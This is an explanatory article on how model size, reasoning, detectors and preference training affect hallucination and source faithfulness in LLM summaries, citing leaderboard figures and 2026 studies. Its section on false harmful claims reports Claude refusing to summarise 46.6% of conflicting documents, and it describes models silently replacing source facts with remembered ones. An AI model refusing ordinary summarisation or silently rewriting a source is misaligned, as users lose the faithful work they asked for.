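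Length matters more for some reasoning models. Alibaba built the preview of QwQ 32B on Qwen2.5 32B, and the preview's summaries were three times as long as Qwen2.5's. At Qwen2.5's error rate per word, about 9% of QwQ's summaries would have been bad, but 16.1% were.

In other comparisons, the model with shorter summaries has the higher error rate. In Vectara's figures, DeepSeek R1's summaries averaged 77 words and DeepSeek V3's averaged 88, yet 14.3% of R1's summaries contained unsupported details, compared with only 3.9% of V3's. Very weak models can also make many errors in short summaries. Google's Flan-T5-large averaged only 21 words, and 18.3% of its summaries contained unsupported details.

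Refusals are easier to rule out as an explanation for the open Qwen series, because every open Qwen model in the table above summarised all the articles. A few other models on the old leaderboard left many articles unsummarised. Qwen2.5-Max, for example, had an answer rate of 88.8%.

Refusals can't explain Flash-Lite's lead in November 2025 either. Vectara's chart of the best models included only those that had summarised at least 95% of the articles. Even if Flash-Lite had declined 5% and would have added unsupported details to every one of those summaries, its hallucination rate would have been about 8%, still below the rates of the reasoning models that exceeded 10%.

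### Does reasoning cause the errors?

A model may draw conclusions during its reasoning that the article doesn't state, then include them in the summary. This would explain why so many reasoning models did badly on the relaunched leaderboard. The DeepSeek models seem to support this explanation. R1 and V3 have the same parameter count and were trained from the same base model, but R1's rate on the old articles was nearly four times V3's.

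The gap between DeepSeek's V3 and its reasoning model, R1, nearly disappeared within months. On the same articles, the March 2025 update of V3 had a rate of 8.0%, which was worse than the original V3, and the May 2025 update of R1 had a rate of 7.7%, which was better than the original R1. How particular releases were trained probably explains more of this than reasoning does.

Comparing one model at different settings is a better test because the weights stay the same. The old leaderboard has three such comparisons:

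| Model | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | off: 4.4% | on: 4.5% |
| GPT-5 | minimal: 4.9% | high: 1.4% |
| o4-mini | low: 6.8% | high: 5.1% |

More reasoning made no difference to Claude. It helped GPT-5 considerably, even though GPT-5's summaries were longer at the high setting (96 words against 84). o4-mini's improvement was small enough to be due to chance. None of the three models got clearly worse, so reasoning by itself does not seem to cause unsupported details in summaries of short news articles.

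It might still do so on long or technical articles, where there is more to infer. The November 2025 announcement doesn't compare the same model with reasoning on and off. Without that comparison, reasoning models' high rates on the new articles could come from reasoning, from the training that accompanies it, or from how HHEM scores their writing style.

Other tests rank reasoning models more favourably. HKU Business School's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models* compared 37 models and found that the 15 reasoning models were generally better at avoiding hallucinations. But its overall result combines factual errors with departures from the user's material, and most models did well at keeping to the material, so much of the difference could come from better recall of facts.

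### Copying from the source

Models also differ in how much of the source's wording they reuse. A summary of the Bergen item that repeated its first sentence would contain no unsupported details. A model that combines three sentences into one can misstate how they relate. If larger models rewrite more freely, they could make as many errors as smaller ones even if they interpret the article more accurately.

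The best evidence for this comes from pruning, which removes some of a trained model's weights, usually by setting them to zero. In *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization*, Chrysostomou, Zhao and colleagues (2024) pruned five instruction-tuned models and had them summarise documents from five datasets. The pruned models hallucinated less than the originals. Their summaries also shared more words with the source, and the researchers suggest that the pruned models may hallucinate less because they rely more on the document.

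Pruning isolates the effect of parameter count better than comparing two sizes of Qwen does, because the pruned model has had the same pretraining and tuning as the original. The pruning results show that removing weights need not make summaries less faithful. But a pruned model, unlike a small one, had many more weights while it was being trained. That may be why pruning reduced hallucination while the smallest Qwen2.5 and Llama models hallucinated so much.

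The study doesn't prove that copying reduced hallucinations. Pruning changed both, and could have affected each separately. A claim may also be easier for a detector to verify when it uses the source's own words, so part of the improvement could come from the measurement. A tester could separate these possibilities by comparing summaries with equal amounts of copying and having people label the hallucinations.

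Copying could also explain why Qwen3's 0.6-billion-parameter model did as well as Llama 3.1 405B. Its summaries were shorter, at 65 words against 86, and it may have taken more of them directly from the article. The leaderboard doesn't measure copying, but Vectara has published the summaries from the old test, so anyone could. The articles in the relaunched test are private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them but also prevents outsiders from checking this explanation on the new results.

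### Changing the detector

A detector that is stricter for one size of model than another could create a false effect of size or hide a real one. For example, the November 2023 copy of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* uses the first version of HHEM, and the August 2025 copy uses HHEM-2.1.

| Model | First HHEM | HHEM-2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.6% | 11.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 5.9% | 10.5% |
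| Llama 2 70B | 5.1% | 5.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.5% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4 | 3.0% | 1.8% |

The average summary lengths for Llama 2 7B and 70B are identical in the two copies, to a tenth of a word, so these are almost certainly the same summaries scored twice. The 2023 scores suggested that size made no difference to Llama 2. With the newer detector, HHEM-2.1, the 70B model's hallucination rate is about half that of the 7B model. If HHEM-2.1 is the better detector, as Vectara says, the older version missed many of the smaller model's errors.

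The next detector might change the results again, particularly above 7 billion parameters, where the differences are small. For example, if large models make subtler errors, HHEM-2.1 might miss a larger share of them, and the curve would look flatter than it is.

Lakara and colleagues suggest that more faithful models make errors that are harder to detect. They trained detectors on the internal activity of their tuned Qwen2.5 models and had each model check its own summaries. But the detectors caught about the same share of bad summaries for the 0.5-billion-parameter model (72%) and the 3-billion one (68%). The F1 score fell from 0.81 for the smaller model to 0.56 for the larger because false alarms made up more of the flags, which tends to happen when there are fewer bad summaries to find. The smaller model had 76 among its 100 test summaries, and the larger had 31.

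Changing the detector can also reverse the order of large models. *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists hallucination rates from FaithJudge, the language-model judge that sees annotated examples. The table shows eight of the models that are also on the old leaderboard:

| Model | HHEM-2.1 | FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high effort | 0.8% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4.5 preview | 1.2% | 11.9% |
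| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 15.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.0% | 11.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.0% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4.3% | 20.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.4% | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek R1, May 2025 | 7.7% | 9.8% |

DeepSeek R1 has the highest hallucination rate of the eight models under HHEM-2.1 and the lowest under FaithJudge. The two sets of rates differ in tasks as well as detector, since FaithJudge's also cover question answering and descriptions of structured data. This disagreement matters because R1's high rate under HHEM is one of the main reasons for thinking that reasoning models write less faithful summaries. Human labels on the same summaries would be needed to show which detector is more accurate.

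## When a larger model's own knowledge replaces what the source says

The news stories in Vectara's test are presumably mostly accurate, so a model that drew on its memory while summarising them would seldom contradict them. A source that is wrong, out of date or unusual conflicts with the model's parametric knowledge. Larger models have usually learned more facts, which improved their factuality more than their faithfulness in the Hallucinations Leaderboard. They therefore have more facts that they could write in place of the source's version. Several studies from 2026 found that larger models make this substitution more often, though how much more depends on the subject, the task and whether the smaller model had learned the fact at all.

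### One altered date

The Battle of White Mountain took place in 1620. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) changed the year to 2013 in a short data record and asked models to turn the record into a sentence or two, using only the record and keeping every value exactly as given. Llama 4 Scout still gave the year as 1620.

When Llama 4 Scout reached the date, the record made 2013 a likely next token because it linked that year with the battle. Training had also made 1620 likely, presumably because many training texts link the battle with that year. In this case the link from training was stronger. A model that had never learned the date would have had only 2013 to copy.

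The output is true but unfaithful, like the summary that placed Bergen on Norway's west coast. It is arguably worse, because that summary kept the rest of the passage intact, while this output omits the source's date. Someone checking the record for mistakes would find none in this sentence. Llama 4 Scout handled another altered record more openly. It rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl because Kryl had not yet been born, so a reader could at least see that something was wrong.

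Tests that use invented facts can't detect when a model replaces what the source says with its own knowledge. In RIKER, models fabricated answers about tenants who weren't in the documents, but they could not replace a rent stated in a lease with the real one, because the leases are invented.

### Restored names in Wikipedia texts

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Factuality*, looked for such corrections in 1,000 Wikipedia texts. They call output "harmful factuality" when it is true but contradicts an incorrect source. The texts came with labels for entities such as people, places and historical periods, which the researchers replaced in two ways.

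The soft method uses BERT, an older language model that represents each name as a vector, or list of numbers. The researchers added random noise to the vector and replaced the name with the token in BERT's vocabulary whose vector was most similar to the result. The noisy vector is

v + α × δ,

where v is the original vector, δ is the noise and α, usually 0.1, sets how much of it to add. "Einstein" might become "Bohr", for example. The hard method asks GPT-4o for a replacement of the same type and similar length, such as "Isaac Newton" for "Albert Einstein".

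Eight models then summarised the altered texts. A program searched each summary for the altered name and the original, which gives four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Altered name in the summary? | Original name in the summary? |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness adherence | Yes | No |
| Harmful factuality | No | Yes |
| Dual presence | Yes | Yes |
| Entity omission | No | No |

Dual presence includes open corrections, which let a reader see what the model changed. In one example, the source calls Kilimanjaro the highest mountain in the world, and the output includes the correction that the highest is Everest, not Kilimanjaro. With harmful factuality, the output gives the reader no sign that the model changed anything.

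The next table shows how often each model restored the original name without keeping the altered one. The "mentioned" columns exclude entities the model omitted, since a model cannot correct a name it doesn't write.

| Model | Soft, all entities | Soft, mentioned | Hard, all entities | Hard, mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.35% | 32% | 2.11% | 10% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.81% | 19% | 1.51% | 8% |
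| GPT-4.1 | 5.88% | 33% | 2.53% | 12% |
| o1 | 3.88% | 25% | 1.91% | 10% |
| o4-mini | 7.65% | 41% | 3.54% | 14% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.88% | 6% | 1.52% | 5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.84% | 13% | 1.51% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.78% | 20% | 1.86% | 6% |

With the soft method, GPT-4o restored the true name in just over 5% of cases, and GPT-4o mini did so about half as often. These rates look low mainly because the summaries left out more than 80% of the altered names. GPT-4o restored about a third of the names it mentioned. The Llama models show the same trend. The 8-billion-parameter model restored names about 2.5 times as often as the 1-billion-parameter model, and about 3.5 times as often when omitted names are excluded.

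The hard method produced much smaller differences, and the three Llama models had almost the same results. One possible reason is that the soft method replaces even a name of several words with a single token, which may not fit the sentence. A model may then be repairing text that looks damaged, perhaps using the rest of the article. The hard method's replacements, written by GPT-4o, should read more naturally, so its results are probably a better guide to how models handle a source with an ordinary factual error.

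Size doesn't explain all of the results. The highest rate with both methods came from o4-mini, presumably one of OpenAI's smaller models. Multiple-choice questions about the hard alterations also showed no consistent trend with size. Offered both names, GPT-4o chose the altered one 67% of the time and GPT-4o mini 76%, but the Llama models chose it 79% of the time at 1 billion parameters, 83% at 3 billion and 76% at 8 billion.

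GPT-4o restored altered names more often when they appeared early in a text, but much of this difference seems to arise because its summaries left out more of the later names. With the soft method, it restored 11.81% of the altered names from the opening quarter of a text, 2.35% from the middle half and 0.97% from the last quarter, a twelvefold difference between the first and last quarters. Its summaries left out 71% of the altered names from the opening quarter and 95% from the last. Among the names it mentioned, the rates were 41%, 31% and 21%, a twofold difference. When GPT-4o rephrased the texts, a task that gives less reason to leave names out, it restored 18% of the altered names from the opening quarter and 14% from the last.

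Names that appear more than once account for some of what remains. With the hard method, GPT-4o restored 4.39% of names in the opening quarter, but only 1.67% when Li and colleagues excluded these repeated names. The rate in the last quarter was 0.64% either way.

Telling the model to use only the given text, and not its internal knowledge, roughly halved the rate of harmful factuality for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 with the soft method. Vectara's relaunched leaderboard includes a similar instruction, so its results may understate how often models correct a source when a user asks for a summary without one.

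### When the smaller model has nothing to substitute

A small model can do well on such a test simply because it never learned the true name. Let k be the share of altered facts whose true version a model has learned, and r the share of those that it restores. Leaving lucky guesses aside, the model restores a share of

k × r

of all the altered facts. Suppose two models both restore 10% of the facts they have learned. If one has learned 28% of the facts and the other 64%, their rates will be 2.8% and 6.4%. The larger model looks more than twice as likely to overrule a source, although it treats a familiar fact in exactly the same way.

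Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) measured the figures of 28% and 64% in *Memory vs. Context?* for the smallest and largest Qwen3 base models they tested, which have 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. In their main experiment, they gave 31 models a false statement followed by a question. For example, they stated that London is the capital of Poland and then asked for Poland's capital. They also tested whether each model could produce the true answer without the false statement. Li and colleagues report no such check for their summaries, so their results can't separate k from r.

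Larger models gave the memorised answer more often. The rank correlation between parameter count and the rate of memorised answers was 0.53 over all types of fact. It was between 0.77 and 0.81 for athletes' sports, books' authors, and companies' founders and headquarters, but only 0.48 for capitals and 0.43 for official languages. Most models above about 1.4 billion parameters had learned the capitals and languages, whereas Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion could name none of the authors. The size effect is therefore weaker for facts that small models also know, which suggests that much of it comes from larger models knowing more facts. It doesn't disappear for those facts, so larger models are probably also more likely to replace the source's answer with their own when they know one.

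Wording mattered more than size in some cases. Changing the question to an unfinished sentence that began with "Of course" shifted Qwen3 14B's rate of memorised answers by up to 95 percentage points. Fouilhé and colleagues also replaced the single false statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on it. All 31 models became more likely to give the source's answer, and the median increase in probability was 0.19. Real documents usually support their claims with more than one sentence, so tests of isolated statements probably exaggerate how often a model would answer from memory instead of from a document.

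### False claims that are also harmful

The largest effect of model size on summaries comes from documents whose claims are often harmful as well as false. For *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of short documents, averaging 264 words, in the style of an institution reporting a large study. The documents in each pair share a template, but one contains a claim that agrees with what models have learned and the other contains a claim that conflicts with it. Topics include health misinformation, social prejudice, arithmetic and disputed political questions.

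A judge model labelled each summary. A summary counts as faithful if it reports the claim at full strength, even if it adds a separate disclaimer. The main measure is the share of faithful summaries for the agreeing documents minus the share for the conflicting ones. Because both sets of documents use the same templates, a gap should not come from one set being harder to read.

The gap was 7.2 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 26.1 for Llama 3.1 70B, which come from the same release. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap with the basic prompt, at 32.3 points.

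Some of these failures are not unsupported details, because the judge also rejected refusals and summaries that softened a claim, for example by changing "confirmed" to "claims". On the conflicting documents about safety or prejudice, Claude refused 46.6% of the time and silently reversed the claim 1.3% of the time. A refusal doesn't attribute anything false to the source, so Claude's large gap is weak evidence that it rewrites sources.

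The gap also depended strongly on the document's subject. Zahraei and colleagues repeated the experiment, this time asking a question about each document instead of requesting a summary. Averaged over 19 open-weight model versions, the gap was 30.6 points for documents about safety or prejudice, 9.5 for facts and mathematics, and 0.5 for disputed questions on which models had no confident answer. Ordinary knowledge overrides the source, but training to avoid harmful content seems to have a much larger effect.

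Instructing models to report the source faithfully raised the overall share of faithful summaries by 17.2 percentage points for Llama 3.1 70B and 17.5 for GPT-4o, but lowered it for five of the fifteen models tested. Gemma 3 12B lost 6.6 points. Without the instruction, it had often restated the false claim and then added a disclaimer, which counts as faithful, but the instruction forbade adding any opinion or judgement. A prompt that suppresses disclaimers can therefore stop a model from harmlessly marking a claim as false.

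### Size and fidelity in compressed text

The most striking support for the claim that larger models are less faithful comes from a study of context compression, which reduces the computation needed to process long sources. In *When Less is More*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) connected two language models. The compressor turns the source into a short series of vectors, and the decoder tries to reproduce the text from them. At a compression rate of 4, a source of 1,000 tokens becomes 250 vectors.

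Training adjusts the compressor to reduce the loss

−Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, Z),

where Z stands for the vectors, xₜ is the correct token at position t, and P is the probability that the decoder gives to that token. The sum covers the compressed text and then the text that follows it, so the decoder has to reconstruct the first and predict the second. A correct token with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3. Larger compressors reached a lower loss, and did so faster.

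This suggested the reconstructions would be better, so Guo and colleagues added two tests of whether they kept the source's details. One checks for knowledge overwriting, in which a model's own knowledge replaces facts in the source. Its questions are about passages with altered facts, such as a statement that Einstein was born in France, and an answer is correct if it matches the altered passage. There are 598 questions from the FaithEval collection and 1,431 from ConflictQA, all about passages that contradict well-known facts.

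The other test looks for semantic drift, in which the topic stays the same but the relations between its parts change. For example, "Alice hit Bob" might become "Bob hit Alice". DeepSeek-R1 wrote 20 questions per passage, such as who did what, what a pronoun refers to and whether a qualification applies. Some questions can't be answered from the passage, which tests for invented details.

The table gives results at a compression rate of 4. Text overlap is a BLEU score, which measures how many short word sequences the reconstruction shares with the original. The web-text questions test for drift.

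| Compressor | Text overlap | Altered facts, FaithEval | Altered facts, ConflictQA | Drift, web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
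| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.59 |

Accuracy on FaithEval's altered facts fell from 0.77 with the smallest Llama compressor to 0.60 with the largest, while text overlap rose from 0.94 to 0.97. Guo and colleagues call this the size-fidelity paradox. In the Qwen3 family, accuracy stayed roughly level up to 8 billion parameters and dropped clearly only at 32 billion, so the evidence for a decline there comes largely from one model.

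#### Effective rank and entropy

Guo and colleagues attribute knowledge overwriting to the way larger compressors spread information across their vectors. They collected the vectors for many texts and calculated the singular values, which measure how strongly the collection extends in each of several independent directions. Dividing each singular value by their sum gives shares p₁, p₂ and so on. The effective rank is then

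exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ).

The effective rank is 3 when three directions have equal shares, but about 1.9 when their shares are 80%, 10% and 10%. It rose steadily from the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 compressor to the 32-billion-parameter one. Guo and colleagues argue that a wider spread across directions leaves more room for knowledge from training to interfere with the source.

To separate this from model size, they followed a single 0.6-billion-parameter compressor through training. Its effective rank peaked after about 2,000 steps and then fell, while its accuracy on altered facts improved. The two had a correlation of −0.93 over this later period. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because any two quantities that change steadily during training will be strongly correlated, even if neither affects the other.

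The paper's explanation for semantic drift is entropy, which measures how uncertain the decoder is about the next token. It is near zero when one token is almost certain and high when many are plausible. Entropy rises with model size according to the paper's abstract but falls according to its introduction. In the measurements, it falls as models grow from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, then rises. Answers were less accurate for passages with higher entropy, with a correlation of −0.82. The rise is a little surprising because the largest compressors had the lowest training loss, and models that predict text better are usually more certain about it.

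#### How far the result extends

The decoder in this experiment has only the vectors, whereas an ordinary summariser can copy any word of the source. If the vectors don't clearly encode an unusual detail, such as a white strawberry, the decoder has to guess and will probably guess a red one. The results are therefore directly relevant to systems that compress documents, but much less so to a 90-billion-parameter model that reads the full text of a report.

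The substituted knowledge may come from the decoder, which produces the answers, rather than from the compressor. The main experiments all used the same decoder, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Guo and colleagues also tried two small Qwen3 decoders, but only with compressors of up to 8 billion parameters. On altered facts, accuracy was 1 to 6 points lower with the 8-billion compressor than with the 4-billion one. They did not check whether the larger drops with the 32- and 90-billion compressors also occur with other decoders.

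The results on web text raise another doubt. Reconstructions from the 90-billion-parameter compressor overlapped almost perfectly with the original, yet 41% of the answers about such text were wrong. This would be odd if the decoder had answered from its reconstruction. It seems more likely that the decoder answered directly from the vectors. If so, the largest compressors may produce vectors that work well for reconstruction but badly for answering questions, which would be a different problem from replacing the source with remembered facts.

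The two largest Llama compressors, the 11-billion and 90-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2, are vision models with extra parts for processing images, while the 1-billion and 3-billion versions handle only text. The sharpest fall among the Llama compressors comes between 3 and 11 billion parameters, where the design changes.

### Ignoring false statements and copying stray words

Contextual entrainment is the tendency of a word to become more likely in a model's output just because it appeared in the prompt. Research on it could be read as evidence that scale helps. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured entrainment in seven Cerebras-GPT models, from 111 million to 13 billion parameters. They placed different texts before questions with known answers, such as the capital of Germany, and recorded how much each text changed the model's logit for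 a wrong answer it contained. A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities.

The table shows the average increase in the wrong answer's logit for the smallest and largest models. The exponent b comes from fitting the curve a × Nᵇ to the increase, where N is the parameter count and a is a constant.

| Text before the question | Example | 111M | 13B | b |
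|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | The capital of Germany is Munich. | 9.69 | 2.30 | −0.33 |
| Related fact | The Eiffel Tower is in Paris. | 7.06 | 3.90 | −0.14 |
| Irrelevant fact | The water is warm. | 3.02 | 4.61 | +0.09 |
| Random word | Calculator. | 0.82 | 1.97 | +0.22 |

For every tenfold increase in parameters, the effect of a false statement roughly halves and the effect of a random word grows by about two-thirds. Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters showed trends in the same directions.

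Kukreja and colleagues describe the first trend as resistance to misinformation, which helps a user who wants the truth but makes a summary less faithful. If a document states that Munich is the capital of Germany, a faithful summary should say so too. After a false statement, the smallest model's logit for the false answer was 5.53 higher than for the true one, or odds of about 250 to 1. In the largest model, the true answer was ahead by 1.03, or nearly 3 to 1. This result agrees with Fouilhé and colleagues that larger models more often override the text. However, the fall from 9.69 to 2.30 overstates the change, because about a third of it arises from the larger model already scoring the false answer higher than the smaller one did before reading the statement.

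Larger models were less likely to write the random word, even though its presence affected them more. "Calculator" got a bigger boost in the largest model, but from a very low starting point. After a random word, the true answer's lead was 8.24 in the largest model and 5.54 in the smallest. Neither model family was instruction-tuned, and the models in both are far smaller than the leading models of late 2026.

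Larger models do not always resist the prompt more strongly. *When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave models a false rule from pseudoscience, several worked examples that followed it, and a question whose real answer differed from the rule's. Among answers that matched either the rule or reality, the share matching reality fell slightly with size, from 27.6% for Qwen3's 0.6-billion-parameter base model to 24.1% for its 14-billion-parameter one. Removing the examples raised that share by about 30 percentage points on average, while removing only the statement of the rule raised it by 7.5. Examples that follow a consistent pattern seem to be much harder to override than a single statement. Models from 2026 varied widely, with GPT-5.6 Sol matching reality 55% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 14%.

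### Where larger models stay closer to the source

When the source is accurate, a model that knows more doesn't necessarily add more of its own knowledge to its answer. Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2024), in *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models*, split 200 Wikipedia articles into sentences that each state one fact. They gave each of nine models between 2 and 50 of these sentences and asked it to use the information to describe the topic. They used an entailment classifier to check which statements in each answer followed from the supplied sentences, and counted the rest as parametric knowledge. In one example, GPT-4o received four facts about the Boeing 717 and added that the aircraft can carry up to 117 passengers.

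The table shows the percentage of statements that came from the supplied sentences.

| Model | 10 sentences | 30 sentences | 50 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62 | 65 | 67 |
| Llama 3 70B | 73 | 74 | 72 |
| Mistral 7B | 48 | 66 | 69 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 58 | 66 | 69 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 69 | 75 | 72 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 48 | 73 | 72 |

Llama 3 70B stayed closer to the supplied text than Llama 3 8B at every length. Mixtral 8x22B stayed closer than the smaller Mistral 7B only when the text was short. But among the three Claude models, Haiku, the smallest, stayed closer than Opus with texts of up to 30 sentences. With 50 sentences, every model except Microsoft's small Phi-3 took about 70% of its statements from the text, so size made little difference.

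About 30% of most models' statements therefore went beyond the source, which would be a very poor result for a summary. But the prompt didn't tell the models to leave out their own knowledge. When Tao and colleagues asked for answers based only on the provided text, in a smaller test with 20 topics, the additions almost disappeared. Larger models' additions were also more often true. These results don't show what the models would do with a source that contradicts their training, because the researchers deliberately chose Wikipedia articles so that the sources would match what the models had learned.

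Kochelka and colleagues, whose study produced the altered battle date, did test for conflict and found very little. They built 1,023 accurate records from questions about Czech and Slovak topics. They also made altered versions by swapping in other real entities of the same type, and fictional versions by swapping in invented ones. Nine open-weight models turned the records into text in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, and Kimi K3 scored each output's faithfulness from 1 to 5.

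| Model group | Accurate records | Altered records | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, over 100B | 4.94 | 4.92 | −0.02 |
| Medium | 4.78 | 4.73 | −0.05 |
| Small | 3.80 | 3.73 | −0.07 |

The large models were the most faithful to the source, and their faithfulness fell the least when its facts had been altered to be wrong. Zahraei and colleagues found the reverse. Differences between the tasks could explain this, since a record with up to nine entries leaves a model little choice about what to include, and few of the altered facts concern health or prejudice.

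The obscurity of the facts probably matters too. When asked to sort records into accurate, altered and fictional, the two large models were right only 52% and 54% of the time, and the small ones did little better than the 33% expected from guessing. So k in the formula was low for every model, and the models had few chances to override a record. Telling them to treat the records as authoritative made almost no difference, presumably because they rarely overrode them anyway.

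Even the small average penalty of 0.05 may come from the judge. Kimi K3, the judge, scored outputs 0.35 points higher than human annotators did on accurate records but only 0.16 points higher on altered ones, a difference almost four times the penalty. With DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview as the judge, the penalty on the same outputs was 0.18, which would have looked like clear evidence that models resist altered facts. A judge also has parametric knowledge, so it can mark down a sentence for being false even when it is faithful to the source. Zahraei and colleagues' judge agreed very closely with human annotators on whether a summary was faithful, so this bias is unlikely to explain a gap of 26 points, though it could easily explain a gap of one or two.

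## How preference optimisation changes faithfulness

In RIKER, several pairs of models of the same size fabricated at very different rates. Preference optimisation is one possible cause, and its effect depends on what the preferred outputs have in common. Training on pairs chosen partly for faithfulness let an 8-billion-parameter model match an untuned 70-billion-parameter one, but several models have become less accurate after training on pairs chosen for general appeal.

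### The DPO loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses a prompt x, a preferred output w and a rejected output l. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average, over all pairs, of

−log σ(β × m),

where

m = log(P(w | x) / P(l | x)) − log(P₀(w | x) / P₀(l | x)).

P is the probability the model assigns to an output during training. P₀ is the probability from the reference model, a frozen copy of the model made before this training. The first logarithm measures how strongly the model now favours w over l, and the second measures the same thing at the start, so m is the shift in its preference. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant β controls how closely the model stays to the reference. When β is large, even a small shift makes the loss low, so further training changes the model little.

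Suppose the prompt is the Bergen passage with a request for a summary. The preferred summary says that Bergen has closed two of its five ferry piers because of rust, and the rejected one says that Bergen has closed all five. The reference model assigns the correct summary twice the probability of the wrong one. Before training, m is 0, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the correct summary eight times as likely as the wrong one, m becomes log(8/2), or about 1.39. With β at 0.5, the value that Lakara and colleagues used, σ rises to 0.67 and the loss falls to 0.41.

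Both summaries begin with "Bergen has closed". Those words add the same amount to both log-probabilities and cancel out, so the training signal comes from the words that differ. If the wrong summary were also clumsier, the model could reduce the loss by learning to avoid clumsy sentences, without becoming more accurate with numbers.

Nothing in the loss refers to faithfulness. Swapping the two labels would train the model to write that all five piers had closed.

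### Pairs chosen for general appeal

People who compare two answers often prefer the more fluent and confident one, even if it is wrong. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about Australia's capital, where an annotator might prefer a polished sentence about Sydney to the bare answer "Canberra". Training on that preference with DPO would make the wrong answer more likely.

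The study tested seven open-weight models on 45,000 pairs, built from a public collection of general preferences and some answers with deliberate errors added. GPT-4o-mini labelled each answer as factual or not. The study's own method, F-DPO, modifies ordinary DPO by swapping the labels when only the preferred answer contains errors. It also replaces m with m − 100 when only the rejected answer contains errors. In the Bergen example, this would keep σ close to zero, so training would continue at full strength instead of easing off as the model learned the pair.

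The table gives the share of test answers that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality.

| Model | Untuned | Ordinary DPO | DPO with labels swapped | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 3.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.4% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 28.0% | 8.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 26.0% | 15.4% |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 17.6% | 8.2% |
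| Gemma 2 2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | not reported | 11.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | not reported | 30.0% |

Ordinary DPO raised the rate in five models and lowered it in the two that started above 40%. The rates are all multiples of 0.2%, which suggests a test of 500 questions. If so, only the increases for Qwen2 7B and Gemma 2 2B are larger than chance would usually produce. But on a separate set of 805 general prompts, ordinary DPO raised the rate in six of the seven models, though by less than a percentage point in four of them.

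Swapping the misordered labels lowered the rate in all five models that Chaduvula and colleagues tested this way, and brought Qwen2 7B's rate slightly below its starting point. The model and the loss were the same, so this is good evidence that the misordered pairs caused the damage. F-DPO improved on ordinary DPO in every model, but Gemma 2 2B still did worse with F-DPO than before any tuning.

This study measures factuality rather than faithfulness to a source, because the judge, GPT-4o-mini, was given only the question and the answer. Its scores also reflect more than factual accuracy. When a prompt asked for a guide to breaking an agency's encryption, the judge scored a compliant answer 1 for factuality, largely because the answer was unethical, and a partial refusal 9.

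*Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) provides more direct evidence about summaries. It compares three models' one-sentence summaries of Reddit posts before and after the models were trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The reward model in this method learns from people's overall preferences. The detector AlignScore was used to check each summary against its post. The average score, out of 100, fell from 84.9 to 73.1 for BART, an older model with 406 million parameters, and from 89.6 to 81.5 for the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, but by only 1.2 points for Llama 3.2 3B. Scores from a second detector, FactCC, also fell for BART and Llama but rose slightly for GPT-J.

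About 60% of the time, ChatGPT nevertheless preferred summaries from models trained with human feedback to those from models that Ye and colleagues had tuned for faithfulness. When they asked it to explain its choices, they found that the summaries it preferred contained more detail than necessary. A judge that prefers extra detail will sometimes reward a summary for details the model invented.

### Errors injected on purpose

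Lakara and colleagues tried to build pairs that differ mainly in faithfulness. The preferred output is the reference summary of a document, and the rejected output is an altered version of that summary. A program first finds named entities in the summary, and a language model replaces them with similar but false values. Llama 3.1 8B then paraphrases at least one sentence and adds information that the source doesn't contain. In the Bergen example, the first step might change Bergen to Trondheim, and the second might add that the closure surprised local businesses. The wording and style otherwise stay close to the original.

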